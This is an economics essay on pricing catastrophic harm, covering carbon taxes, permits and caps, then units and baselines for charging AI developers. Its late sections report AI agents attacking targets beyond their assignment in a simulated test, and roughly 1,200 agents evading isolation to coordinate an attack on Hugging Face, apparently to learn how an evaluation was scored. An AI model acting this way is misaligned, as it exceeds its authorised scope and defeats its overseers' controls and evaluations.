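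The regulator has to know the expected harm at every quantity a company might choose, including quantities nobody has ever tried, but it doesn't have to know the company's costs or profits. If tanks earned only $600,000 each, the company would choose three without any change to the schedule. The regulator would also have to know how likely various levels of cost are to find the best cap or the best single rate.

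The harm schedule for a catastrophe is hard to estimate. Kaplow and Shavell argue that this difficulty does not justify the common preference for a fixed limit, because a limit is itself a schedule, in which the charge is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. A regulator unsure about the harm has no reason to think that this extreme schedule fits the harm better than the regulator's own best estimate. The argument assumes that harm and control costs are unrelated. If they tend to be high together, the best schedule is somewhat different.

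*The Corrective Tax versus Liability* raises the more practical objection that a state can rarely build into a tax every variable that significantly affects expected harm. The expected harm from an explosion depends on the number of tanks, but also on maintenance, staff training and the distance to the nearest houses. A tax charged only by the tank gives a company no reason to spend money on the other three. The state can add the most important variables to the tax schedule, but only those an inspector can measure before an accident.

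### When many emitters share the harm

The harm from one company's carbon dioxide emissions depends on what everyone else emits, so each company's bill would have to depend on the world total, which nobody knows when the company decides how much to emit. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that companies would soon learn to forecast the rate they would be charged, as they forecast the prices of materials, or that the state could post a rate and correct it each period. That seems reasonable for smog, but it is riskier for a pollutant that accumulates toward an irreversible threshold, because emissions from early mistakes stay in the air.

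They also describe a permit system that doesn't depend on trial and error. The state issues numbered permits that companies can trade. To use a permit, a company pays a fee equal to the harm done by the unit of emissions with that number, so the fee for permit 500 equals the harm done by the five-hundredth unit. Companies use the cheapest permits first and stop when the next fee is more than another unit of emissions is worth to them.

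In the threshold example, with the threshold somewhere in the last 100 billion tons, the first 900 billion permits would be free and the rest would cost $1,000 each. If companies used 950 billion permits, the state would collect $50 trillion, equal to the expected loss. Since all permits allow the same emissions, the free ones would also trade at $1,000, and every company would face the correct price for one more ton. A plain tax of $1,000 per ton would give the same incentive but collect $950 trillion, nineteen times the expected loss. A tax at the correct rate may therefore raise far more than the expected loss it is meant to cover, and the state has to decide who gets the difference.

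*Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* (2010) applies the idea to carbon. Expected damage per ton rises as emissions grow, so the essay recommends either a tax that rises with emissions or a permit system in which the state adjusts the number of permits to produce the same price.

### A cap when damage is steep

In his 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*, Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator who doesn't know companies' costs should set a price or a quantity. He found that a tax does better when the cost of cutting another ton changes faster with the quantity than the harm from another ton does, and that a cap does better when the reverse is true.

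Suppose a region's factories emit about 50 tons of a pollutant, and the fiftieth ton does $100 of harm. That ton is worth either $80 or $120 to the factories, with equal probability, and each further ton is worth $1 less. The regulator must choose between a fixed tax of $100 and a cap of 50 tons before learning which value is correct. The loss in the table is how far the result falls short of the best possible one.

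| Increase in harm with each further ton | Best emissions | Emissions with the tax | Loss with the tax | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 46 or 54 | 30 or 70 | $640 | $40 |
| $0.25 | 34 or 66 | 30 or 70 | $10 | $160 |

When harm is steep, emissions of 70 tons are very damaging, and a fixed tax allows them whenever they are valuable enough to the factories. When harm is nearly flat, the exact quantity matters little, and the cap imposes high costs for a small benefit. In this straight-line case the difference is

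advantage of the tax = σ² × (c − h) ÷ (2c²)

where σ² is the variance of the factories' costs (here 400), c is how much the value of a ton falls with each further ton, and h is how much the harm rises. With c = 1, this gives −$600 in the first row and +$150 in the second.

Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman's result depends on holding the tax at one rate even though the harm per ton varies. He justified a single rate as simple and easy to understand, but taxpayers cope with income taxes that have many rates. If the bill followed the harm schedule, the factories would choose the best quantity in both rows and the loss would be zero. They are right, so the steep case is really an argument against a fixed rate. A cap is still the better choice for a government that can't vary the rate, as long as it is fairly sure where the harm starts to rise steeply.

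For carbon dioxide, the choice between a tax and a limit may depend on the period considered. One year's emissions add so little to the amount already in the air that the harm per ton barely changes within the year, which favours a tax. Over a century, emissions might cross a threshold, and the harm per ton could rise steeply enough to favour a limit on total emissions.

### Caps that nobody enforces

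A national government can enforce a cap, but countries that agree on a worldwide limit have to rely largely on each other's promises. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that the threshold for catastrophe can itself enforce the limit. If everyone knows where the threshold is and avoiding it is well worth the cost, each country has reason to do its share, because holding back would bring on the catastrophe.

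*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players first made a nonbinding proposal for the group total and a nonbinding pledge of their own contribution. They then bought chips without seeing the others' choices.

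In some games, a computerised spinning wheel set the size of the loss afterward, between €10 and €20. In others, it set the threshold, between 100 and 200 chips.

| What the players knew | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

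Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, even though players proposed and pledged more than before. When they knew the loss but not the threshold, 82% gave less than they had pledged.

The players' incentives explain the result. With a known threshold, a player whose group needs 15 chips from each member spends €6 to avoid losing €15. With a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range raises the chance of safety by one percentage point. The chip is then worth €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 for the added safety plus the usual €0.05, so a selfish player won't pay €1 for it, even though it is worth €2 to the whole group.

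That €2 is a hazard price. Each chip benefits the other nine players by €1.80. If an outside authority had charged players that amount for each chip they did not buy, it would have been in their interest to buy all 200. With a known threshold, no constant price per chip would make sense, because the chip that reaches the threshold prevents the loss and the rest have almost no effect. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore undermines a voluntary cap but makes a price per unit possible, if someone can collect it. The experiment had no such authority, so it is evidence about treaties and doesn't show that an enforced cap would fail.

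Suppose the group is about to buy enough chips to be completely safe. A player who withholds an expensive chip saves €0.95 and raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the uncertain range. Withholding pays if the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges.

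| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they appear to come from the same games, so only the three middle rows should count as new evidence.

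Later experiments let players react to each other over ten rounds, and the collapse was less complete. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) put 240 people in groups of six, gave each person $40, and took away 90% of whatever they had left if their group missed its threshold. With a known threshold of $120, 90% of groups raised enough. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% reached $120, although the average group contribution fell only from $119 to $101. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range to between $108 and $132. Of these ten groups, seven reached $120, but only two reached the $132 that was certain to meet the threshold. With ten groups per condition, the improvement from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant.

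A larger experiment with 750 people qualifies both halves of the original finding. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports that 80% of groups still reached 100 tokens when the threshold was between 50 and 150. When players knew that the threshold was 150, three-quarters of everything they had, only 64% of groups reached it. A known threshold seems to help most when reaching it takes a smaller share of what players have. For climate change, where the threshold is uncertain and avoiding catastrophe may be expensive, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that punish countries for staying out, as the Montreal Protocol did with the trade restrictions that protected the ozone layer.

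### A price derived from a target

A government can also set a limit first, such as net-zero emissions by 2050, and then calculate the price that would achieve it. It uses a model to find the cheapest way to meet the limit, and the cost of the last ton cut in each year becomes that year's carbon price. The United Kingdom has assessed climate policies this way since 2009. In the Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition's *Leading Economists* (2017), a commission led by Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz recommended at least $40 to $80 per ton by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030 to meet the world's agreed climate goals.

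Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021) argue in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* that the usual integrated assessment models have flawed foundations, and that the flaws matter most when the risks are immense and the response has to transform the economy. Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues (2022) apply the argument to the US pledge of net zero by 2050 in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal*. The Roosevelt Institute, which published the 2022 brief, calls past official estimates of the social cost of carbon unreliable and too low to achieve the agreed targets.

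The threshold example is a good case for their approach. If the threshold is certain to lie between 900 and 1,000 billion tons, the best policy may well be to stop at exactly 900 billion. The harm from one more ton is zero just below that point and $1,000 just above it, so the damage estimate doesn't determine a tax. The right rate is whatever makes emitters stop there. If the last ton they have to give up is worth $300 to them, the tax should be $300, and finding that number requires studying the cost of cutting emissions.

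The main objection to deriving a price from a target is that the price doesn't show whether the target is a good one. In *Keep climate policy focused on the social cost of carbon*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) stress that such a price measures only costs, not benefits. A government without a target would have a price of zero. They add that a country using only its own target ignores the harm its emissions do abroad, and that US law often requires agencies to compare benefits with costs.

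The price also depends on guesses about technologies and policies decades ahead. Aldy and colleagues cite a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in which the prices needed to limit warming to 1.5 °C range from $135 to $5,500 per ton. British analysts substantially lowered their figure by assuming Britain would buy emission cuts from abroad after 2030.

Some of these objections also apply to the SCC. Aldy and colleagues compare the spread of target-based prices with that of the US working group's simulations, which all use the same three models and a few fixed discount rates. Published SCC estimates as a whole run from about $2 to $1,800, a proportionally wider range than the $135 to $5,500 for target-based prices. The SCC has also proved vulnerable to politics. Aldy and colleagues hoped that regular scientific review would make it harder for a later administration to undercut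 the estimate, but in 2025 the US government stopped maintaining a uniform one.

I think Aldy and colleagues are right about how to choose a target, and Stern and Stiglitz have the better method once a government has chosen one. Mixing the two jobs leads to circular reasoning. If the target implies a price of $100 a ton and an agency approves a measure because it cuts emissions for $90 a ton, the agency has shown that the measure is a cheap way to meet the target, but not that each ton does at least $90 of harm.

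### When the correct price supports the wrong outcome

All of this becomes harder if harm stops rising after a certain point. Economists call such a harm schedule non-convex. Kaplow and Shavell note in a footnote that adjusting permits step by step may then lead to a result that is better than the nearby alternatives but not the best overall.

David Starrett showed in 1972 that harmful side effects can easily produce this shape. Once pollution has ruined a fishery and the owner has closed it, more pollution does the owner no further harm, so the harm per ton drops to zero. William Baumol and Wallace Oates discuss the same problem in *The Theory of Environmental Policy*. If the side effect is strong enough, an economy can have several local optima, and prices that are correct at each of them don't show which is best.

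Suppose a factory can release up to 100 tons of waste into a lake. The first ton is worth about $100 to the factory, and each further ton is worth $1 less. The first ton does almost no harm, and each further ton does $4 more harm than the last, until at 50 tons all the fish are dead and the total loss is $5,000.

| Tons released | Value to the factory | Harm to the fishery | Net benefit | Harm from one more ton |
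|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 | $1,800 | $800 | $1,000 | $80 |
| 50 | $3,750 | $5,000 | −$1,250 | $0 |
| 80 | $4,800 | $5,000 | −$200 | $0 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |

The net benefit has two peaks, at 20 tons and at 100. If the factory releases 20 tons, one more ton does $80 of harm, and a tax of $80 keeps it there. If it releases 100 tons, one more ton does no harm, so the correct marginal tax is zero, which keeps the factory at 100. A regulator who starts from the dead lake will measure the marginal harm and set the tax correctly, but won't discover that society would be $1,000 better off at 20 tons. Small cuts won't reveal this either, because cutting from 100 tons to 80 costs the factory $200 and saves no fish.

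An average price does even worse here. Dividing $5,000 by 100 tons gives $50 per ton, and at that rate the factory releases 50 tons, the worst possible quantity. An average is still useful for judging the whole cut, which is what Pindyck's method is meant to do. Going from 100 tons to 20 avoids $4,200 of harm, or $52.50 per ton, and costs the factory $3,200, or $40 per ton, so the cut is worthwhile. The government could then impose a cap of 20 tons, or derive the $80 tax from that target. Billing the factory for the full harm would also work, because after paying the bill it would gain $1,000 at 20 tons and nothing at 100.

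The full bill works because one company controls the whole quantity. If a hundred factories each released one ton into a dead lake, none of them could bring back the fish by stopping alone, so a bill for the harm each one adds would be zero. Someone has to compare the two peaks, choose one, and move all the factories to it together.

A catastrophe follows the same pattern when the world is on course to go well past the threshold, because its probability cannot rise above 100%. If the threshold lies between 900 and 1,000 billion tons and the world is heading for 1,200 billion, emitting one ton less only delays the loss, and that delay was worth about $50 in the earlier example. Yet cutting 300 billion tons at an average of $200 a ton would cost $60 trillion and avert a loss of $100 trillion.

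## Choosing a unit for AI risk

Carbon taxes, permits and harm schedules all need a quantity that someone can count. For climate change, that quantity is the ton. A government that wanted to charge AI developers for catastrophic risk would first have to decide what to count, and the ton shows what a good unit needs:

1. Someone other than the payer can measure it. An inspector can calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns.
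2. Every unit does about the same harm. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a ton from a well-run power station warms the world as much as a ton from a badly run one.
3. One unit is small beside the total, and so is the number of units that any one payer controls.
4. Cutting units cuts the risk.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, set similar requirements for the base of an AI tax, the quantity taxed. Authorities must be able to verify it from records. If the tax is meant to correct behaviour, the base should be the harmful activity or the closest measurable proxy, and the company must still be able to reduce it.

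Six candidates for AI do much worse than the ton:

| Candidate unit | Measurable? | Alike in harm? | Small? | Do fewer units mean less risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation of training compute | Mostly | No | Yes, but a whole training run may not be | Usually |
| Token or agent-hour of use | Partly | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Researcher-year | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the research |
| Month of faster progress | No | No | Perhaps | Unclear |
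| Model release | Yes | No | Not for the most capable models | Sometimes |
| Percentage point of catastrophe probability | No | Yes | Yes, if divided finely enough | Yes, by definition |

### What existing tax proposals are for

Most proposals for taxing AI are about jobs and public revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists proposed taxes on capital income, wealth, robots, AI chips and tokens, and studies how such taxes affect inequality. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* says that some supporters of a tax on computing want to slow job losses, while others want to replace the revenue governments get from taxing labour. It rejects both reasons, and quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare taxing AI computing to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a corrective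 tax on the computing operations each company uses, but to encourage efficiency.

These proposals don't require an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A rate that replaces lost payroll tax would equal the expected harm from a catastrophe only by luck.

Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk as an external cost, because developers keep the gains from powerful models while everyone, including future generations, bears the risk. But they regard its probability and expected harm as speculative, and think low-probability events are hard to quantify in advance. To address the risks of large models, they suggest taxing profits above an ordinary level. They acknowledge that this would not price any particular harm at the margin. A developer that halved its risk without changing its profits would owe the same tax, and one that made no profit would owe nothing, however dangerous its models were.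 The tax could still fund government oversight, another of their reasons for taxing AI.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that computers perform to train a model. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI both treat training compute as a proxy for a model's capability and risk. They also concede that a tax on operations may be easier to audit than the token tax they prefer.

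Faivre and Cen point out that companies could avoid a tax on purchases of computing time by building their own data centres. Extending the tax to internal use would prevent this, but it would have to be charged per unit because internal use has no market price.

One proposal of this kind does target existential risk. Sammet and Wale, in *Data Taxation*, would tax a training run by the size of the model and the amount of data:

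tax = fee after training − fee before training

fee = parameters × bytes of data × γ − cap, or zero if that is negative

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, γ is a rate that varies with the type of data, and the cap exempts small models. Because of the subtraction, a company that trains an existing model further pays only for what it adds. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so this is close to a compute tax.

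In Sammet and Wale's example, which has no cap, the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 45 terabytes of text, is $1 billion. At the same rate, the tax on a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images is 73 cents. The formula separates large general models from small specialised ones very well. But Sammet and Wale start from the $1 billion and work back to the rate, so the tax doesn't reflect any estimate of harm.

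A rate based on harm would divide the expected harm from a system by the number of operations used to train it. The following figures are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. Suppose a new system adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 340 million people, and the analyst values each life at $10 million, the value of a statistical life used earlier. The total loss would be $3,400 trillion, so the expected harm is $340 billion. If training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the rate would be about $0.68 per 10¹⁵ operations.

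The rate looks like a price per ton, but it fails the second test badly. Suppose the 1-in-10,000 figure is the average for two developers. One tests its system thoroughly, limits who can use it and guards it against theft, while the other does none of this.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Added chance of catastrophe | 1 in 50,000 | 9 in 50,000 |
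| Expected harm | $68 billion | $612 billion |
| Charge at $0.68 per 10¹⁵ operations | $340 billion | $340 billion |

The careless developer could avert $544 billion of expected harm by copying the careful one, but its bill would stay the same. The charge may even discourage safety work. If the careful developer uses 5% more computing to train its system to refuse dangerous requests, it owes another $17 billion, even though the system is now safer. Faivre and Cen similarly warn that a tax on any form of training could discourage beneficial training that companies do after the main run. The tax on explosives tanks has the same problem, but it is worse here because differences in care may matter far more than differences in compute.

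The rate would also go out of date. Irwin and colleagues imagine a developer that learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half as many operations. Its tax would halve, although the output would replace as much human work as before. They argue that operations are therefore an unstable measure of economic value, and the same applies to danger. If next year's developers can build an equally dangerous system with 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the charge falls to $170 billion while the risk stays the same. To restore the original charge, the government would have to double the rate to $1.36.

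Even with constant efficiency and equal care, $0.68 is an average. It would be too low for the last operations if risk rose faster than compute, as it did with the explosives tanks. A harm schedule could account for this, but nobody knows its shape for AI.

In a comment on *Data Taxation*, Lester raises another difficulty. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, so each can pay the same price per ton. But the first company to train a model of a new generation adds a lot of risk by advancing what AI can do, and a later company that trains a similar model adds less. He suggests charging only for models above some fraction, say 30%, of the leading model's size, in proportion to how far they exceed it. This would follow the frontier better than a fixed rate per operation, but it would still charge careful and careless leaders the same. Faivre and Cen also think size thresholds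 are brittle because companies can restructure to stay just below them.

So compute is a reasonable way to find the models that might be dangerous, but a poor measure of how dangerous each one is.

### Tokens and hours of use

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Token taxes have attracted more political interest than compute taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) discusses a charge per token suggested by the investor Mark Cuban and a "Token Tax" in the politician Mallory McMorrow's plan to protect workers.

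Irwin and colleagues propose a version of the tax that adds a percentage to the price of using a model. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. The tax is meant to limit economic damage, such as lost tax revenue, falling living standards and wider gaps between rich and poor countries. It would therefore apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business supplies to another would be exempt.

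That exemption makes sense for an economic tax, but it leaves out much of what matters for catastrophic risk. A developer that uses its own models to help build their successors makes no sale, so it would pay nothing. Faivre and Cen likewise note that a tax on tokens or on paid access to a model largely misses the training and development that produce the model.

Tokens are also hard to count. Irwin and colleagues write that tokens "are not a standard unit of measurement". The software that splits text into tokens differs between models, and the same sentence can have a different count when translated into another language. Only the company that runs a model can see the whole process, so it could report fewer tokens to the tax authority than it bills to customers, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning.

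The proposed remedy has three stages. Cloud computing companies would first check the reported counts against their own logs. If that failed, the authority would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. At present only the last stage would work, because researchers have not yet developed methods for the other two. Companies that run openly available models on their own machines would escape all three stages unless governments could track the hardware.

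Falling prices are less of a problem for a corrective tax than for one that raises revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites an observation that prices per token have fallen roughly 200-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge per token that began at 10% of the price would be twenty times the price a year later, far too high for a tax meant to take a modest share of sales. But a corrective tax should follow harm, and the harm a token can do doesn't fall with the cost of producing it.

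The more serious problem is that the harm per token varies enormously. A thousand recipes could use as many tokens as one useful answer to someone trying to build a biological weapon. A single rate would be far too high for nearly every token and far too low for a few.

Hours worked by AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, might track exposure to risk better than tokens do, much as miles driven track exposure to car accidents. Hours are also easy to log. But an agent that can change software on a company's servers poses different risks from one that can only search a library catalogue, and faster agents do more in each hour. The number of agents working at the same time may matter too.

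### Researchers, months and releases

A government could also tax the people who build AI. If offsetting the risk cost $1 billion a year, and 20,000 AI researchers were responsible for all of it, the charge would be $50,000 per researcher-year. Payroll records would make it easy to collect. But the $1 billion measures the cost of preventing the harm rather than the harm itself, so the charge resembles a carbon price derived from a target. The charge would also be the same for a year spent making models more capable as for a year spent making them safer, unless an inspector could tell the two apart. Faivre and Cen point out that companies already lower their payroll taxes when they replace employees with AI. A tax on researchers would similarly reward a laboratory for handing its research to AI agents, which could easily raise the risk.

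Another possible unit is a month of faster progress, since people who argue about whether to slow AI down often compare risk with time. Nobody can observe this unit, because it depends on when the same progress would have happened otherwise. It may also raise risk in some cases and lower it in others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can lower the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and makes people richer sooner, so they become willing to give up more for safety.

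Suppose society has to pass through a dangerous stage that lasts twenty years, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 2%. Getting through in ten years would cut it to about 1% if the yearly risk stayed the same. But if the faster pace raised the yearly risk above 0.2%, the total risk would be higher than at the slower pace.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies to an acceleration that affects all sectors alike, and they accept that acceleration can raise risk when policy fails badly enough or when the acceleration itself is dangerous. Their main case doesn't cover a laboratory that speeds up AI capabilities while safety research continues at its old pace. So their paper is weak evidence that such a laboratory lowers the risk, but good evidence that a fixed charge per month would sometimes be wrong in direction as well as size.

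Model releases are easier to count, and developers already make many of their safety decisions when they release a model. But a minor update and a new flagship model each count as one release. A charge per release would encourage developers to combine several improvements into one large release, or to keep a powerful model for internal use. Faivre and Cen observe that making a frontier model freely available without safeguards does irreversible harm, so releasing fewer models later would not undo it.

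Releases also fail the third test. Writing when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models, Lester guessed that fewer than five companies at any time had a realistic chance of being first to build AI with general human abilities, and that no more than about twenty could meaningfully advance the field. With so few companies, he thinks it would be more practical to require permission for each very large model than to tax it. A release is therefore a sensible time to assess a system, but the result will vary between releases and depend on what else is already available.

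### Does the risk grow in small steps?

The case for a price per unit would be stronger if AI became dangerous gradually, with each new model adding a little to the risk. The best evidence that it does is the steady rise of broad measures of capability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, but it has been fairly stable since, at roughly 15 points a year.

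Such a steady trend helps people forecast what the next models will be able to do, but it doesn't show that each point on the index adds the same risk. The index's points aren't units of danger, and an average over many tests can rise smoothly while one important ability improves suddenly.

Single tests have produced such jumps. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems into unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% from the leading models in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), 30% in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 63% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a different setup that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with. The higher score required no additional training compute, so a charge per operation would not have changed.

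The UK's AI Security Institute got a more worrying result when it tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web, September 2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. These rates measure something closer to a dangerous act than a puzzle score does, but they come from a simulation and are not the probability of a real attack, let alone of a catastrophe.

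Steady trends and sudden jumps can both be real. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same, independent chance of completing each step.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an attack requires ten independent steps, raising the success rate on each from 50% to 80% multiplies the chance that the whole attack succeeds by more than a hundred. A broad index of mostly single-step tasks would show an unremarkable gain. An analyst who calculated the price per point of capability from the weaker model would therefore charge far too little for the stronger one. The example assumes that attacks have this many steps and that defenders don't adapt as the models improve, and either assumption may be wrong for real catastrophes.

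Large steps also come from many agents failing together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

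A price per agent-hour is accurate only if the harm from a thousand agents is roughly a thousand times the harm from one. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If they fail independently, about twelve misbehave on an average day, and a disaster that requires 700 to misbehave at once is practically impossible. If they all share one flaw, there is a 1% chance each day that all 1,200 misbehave together. The average is still twelve, but the disaster can now happen. Copies of a model share its flaws, and agents that can communicate may also influence each other, so the second case is more realistic for AI.

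The incident is strong evidence that agents can fail in large groups even when their developer has tried to separate them. A tax on sales would have missed it, because the agents were working in an evaluation and no customer was buying their tokens. The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the agents broke into only one company's systems, apparently to find out about a score, and nothing in METR's account shows how often such failures would lead to mass deaths.

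The jumps matter more for pricing than the steady trend does. A smooth index justifies a fixed price only if risk follows the index closely, and there is no good evidence that it does.

### Using probability as the unit

The remaining candidate is the probability of catastrophe. Expected welfare is linear in probability, so small increases of the same size do the same expected harm, whether they come from a large training run, a careless release or a stolen model. A whole percentage point is too large a unit for most purposes, since 1% of the $3,400 trillion loss in the illustration is $34 trillion. Some people who work on AI risk therefore measure it in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. In the illustration, a one-in-a-million chance of the loss is worth $3.4 billion. The careful developer adds 20 of these units and owes $68 billion, while the careless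 one adds 180 and owes $612 billion. Each would gain from any safety measure that cost less than the expected harm it prevented.

Economists already use probability this way in theory. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much existential risk a government that cares only about people's welfare would accept in exchange for faster growth. In one baseline case, advanced AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and any extinction happens as soon as AI takes over. The government should then allow the AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. If development could not be stopped, the government would pay at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid a risk of even around 1%, which the paper places at the very bottom of the range among AI experts. These results show how a government could use a probability, but not how it could find out whether a particular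 system's risk is above or below 0.28%.

A record of safe releases doesn't help much either. If each release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of fifty releases without one is 99.5%. If the true risk is ten times as high, that chance is still 95%. Fifty safe releases would hardly distinguish between the two, although the correct charge per release would be $340 billion in one case and $3.4 trillion in the other. Safety tests can measure how often a model does something dangerous in a simulation, but turning that into a probability of catastrophe requires judgements about who will use the model, what safeguards will be in place and how well other people will respond.

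A developer that reported its own probability would have a strong reason to understate it, since each one-in-a-million chance it reported would cost it $3.4 billion. Irwin and colleagues expect companies to misreport tokens to save far less, and an auditor might at least be able to check tokens against logs.

The leading developers don't appear to publish a numerical probability of catastrophe for any of their models, and their safety documents use verbal ratings. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, February 2026) treats that model as "High" in cybersecurity capability as a precaution. In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it named Astra its first model at that level. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly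 uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that the model did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

These ratings describe what a model can do, or could help someone do. The risk also depends on how the developer deploys the model. OpenAI, for example, rated Astra "Critical" but released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Two models with the same rating could therefore pose very different risks.

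A regulator could attach assumed probabilities to the risk labels. If "High" meant a 1-in-100,000 chance of the loss in the illustration and "Critical" meant 1 in 10,000, the charges would be $34 billion and $340 billion. A developer whose model was near the boundary would then owe $306 billion more if it were rated "Critical" instead of "High". Faivre and Cen expect companies to game safety benchmarks even when the reward is a tax exemption, and the temptation here would be much greater.

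Probability is still the best unit in theory, because it is the only one that would charge the careful and careless developers correctly. But it can't be measured directly, as fuel and electricity use can. Training compute can help a regulator decide which models to examine, but independent assessors would have to estimate the probability, and they should publish a range. If they put it between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the charge in the illustration could be anywhere from $34 billion to $3.4 trillion.

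## Choosing a baseline when several developers compete

An assessor who has estimated the chance of a catastrophe still has to decide how much of it to attribute to a new AI system. The system's marginal risk is the risk it adds relative to a baseline, a chosen state of the world without it. For a ton of carbon dioxide, the baseline is the model run without the extra emissions. For AI there are several possible baselines, and the choice among them can entirely determine the system's marginal risk.

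Suppose that releasing a new model would bring next year's chance of a catastrophic cyberattack to 2%, and that the attack would do $1 trillion of damage.

| Baseline | Chance of attack on the baseline | Added risk, in percentage points | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without modern AI | 1.0% | 1.0 | $10 billion |
| The world when the company released its last model | 1.5% | 0.5 | $5 billion |
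| Today's models | 1.8% | 0.2 | $2 billion |
| Today's models plus an equivalent one that a rival is about to release | 2.0% | 0 | $0 |

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently say which type they use. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divide baselines more finely into human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

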